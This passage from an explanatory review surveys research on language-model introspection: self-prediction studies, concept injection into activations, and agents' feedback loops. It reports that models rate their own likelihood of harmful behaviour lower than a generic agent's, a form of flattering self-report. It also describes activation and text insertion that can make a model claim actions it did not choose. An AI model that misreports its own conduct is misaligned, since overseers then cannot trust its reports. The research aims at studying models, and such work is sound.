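In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a similar comparison to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. They trained one model to answer questions about itself, such as what the second character of its reply to a given message would be. They trained a second model to answer the same questions about the first, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may have *privileged access*, or information about its internal state that an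 outside observer lacks. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model could get such answers by simulating its own reply and reading off the second character, without representing anything about itself. Simulation might also explain the failures, since a model cannot work through a long reply before producing its first token.

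A model may also predict itself well simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. They measured which sentence in a pair each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no sign of privileged access.

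Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict themselves and each other. For each model, the other's predictions of its behaviour were as accurate as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than a different model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models came from different families, so Song and colleagues' point about similarity may account for some of the advantage.

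The broadest of these tests is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which uses nine sets of evaluations to cover bias, giving in to pressure, lying, breaking rules and other behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model did these things in different situations and asked the model to predict the rates. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They then asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives correlations between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column covers only predictions of how well the model would do in different subjects.

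| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Success by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
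| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better overall than asking it about AI agents in general. The average of the other models' answers did better still, though averaging several forecasts also removes some noise. A fairer test is whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour, and the advantage was only 0.02. The leading models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. One clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

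### Forecasting success

An agent that could predict its own success could use those predictions to decide when to ask for help. Ward cites a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But a model can do this by estimating how hard the questions are for models in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in success between subjects was specific to the model. The average scores of other models therefore predicted a model's success very well, and information specific to that model could improve the predictions only slightly.

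In two evaluations of tool-using agents, most of the variation in behaviour was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved predictions much more than it did. After seeing the exact starting situation, models predicted their own behaviour with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. Their predictions for a generic agent were less accurate (−0.09 and 0.02), but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour just as well as its own answers did (0.24 and 0.21). The correlations may be low partly because a long series of actions is hard to forecast from its first step.

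Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some predictions but changed the behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it had behaved before training. The petrol forecaster's records went out of date in the same way each time it published a new forecast.

### Concepts inserted into the activations

Some researchers have tested internal access more directly by asking models to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues repeated one such test and found that a simple classifier given only the input text matched the model's accuracy. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

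Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the model's activations without changing the text. To represent "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations after asking it to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the residual stream while the model answered a question. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

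Claude Opus 4.1, a leading Anthropic model in 2025, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

An injection changes the network's calculations without changing its input, much as radiation changed the number in the rover's memory cell. The model cannot learn from its training documents or its prompt which trials include an injection, so a reliable report must depend on what happens in the network during that trial. These experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about the running system than a correct answer about the model's name.

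The information may be very limited, however. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 per cent of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of the wrong concepts it named were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. Some of its positive answers were also clearly false. At one setting, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

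Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting injections in particular or anything unusual. In some trials, the researchers injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

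*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal state can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the state and does not directly translate the change into an answer. Even a general alarm would be useful to an agent that needs to know whether its hardware is working, just as a computer can use a checksum to detect corrupted data without identifying which bit changed or why.

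*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects a change injected into its internal activations. Some components in the layers after the injection respond to the change and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model say there was no injection. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

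Models can also have information that they do not report. When the same researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

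Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this gap between information and report. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model answered. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of the training they studied, the model reached 89.6 per cent. But the classifier scored 37.2 per cent even on a network with random weights. The disturbance therefore leaves an easily detected trace, which a model could find without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

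It is unclear how well any of this would work for real hardware faults. A faulty chip is unlikely to add the pattern for a specific concept, such as "bread", to the activations. Random patterns may be closer to what a fault would produce, but Opus 4.1 reported only 9 out of 100 of them, even when Lindsey made them stronger than the concepts it detected best.

### The missing loop

In 2023, Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov argued that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results, and they expected closing the loop to make models more self-aware. Ward connects this with Peter Godfrey-Smith's claim that animals acquired a concept of self as a by-product of evolving to tell sensations caused by their own movements from those caused by their surroundings.

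A model learning to predict existing documents has no feedback loop from its outputs to its inputs, because its predictions do not change the documents. A chatbot has a weak loop, since if it recommends a recipe, it sees the user's reply but not the meal. A later model could learn how the meal turned out if the user wrote about it online and the text became training data, but that might take months.

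An agent with tools can get feedback in seconds. It can change a program, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Within a task, it can therefore see the effects of its actions and adjust, as long as its tools can observe those effects. But the network's weights usually don't change during use, so the agent keeps what it has learned only while that information stays in its context or in notes it can read later.

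Developers can train such lessons into an agent's weights by rewarding success. Meulemans and colleagues observe that this training usually uses the model's ability to predict text only as a starting point for its policy. It reinforces actions that worked, but does not directly teach the model to predict the effects of its actions. An agent could therefore get better at repairing programs without getting better at predicting which repairs will fail.

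An agent also cannot tell from feedback alone what caused a change. If a test passes after the agent edits a program, the edit may have fixed the program, or somebody may have restarted a server at the same time. To check, the agent can undo the edit and rerun the test, which is a small version of the randomised experiment that Sun and colleagues' agent used to find its body.

A language model can be wrong about which actions are its own, because its actions and observations are all tokens in one text. Lindsey tested this by inserting the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about it, Opus 4.1 typically said the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well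 as the text. This dependence helps the model recognise words that somebody else has inserted, but it also means that altered activations can make it claim an action it did not choose.

An agent cannot observe some of its other effects unless somebody provides a tool to measure them. Generating each token uses electricity and heats a processor, but the agent observes neither. If a developer gave it a power meter, it could compare readings from long and short calculations, but it would still have to find out whether the meter was attached to the right machine.
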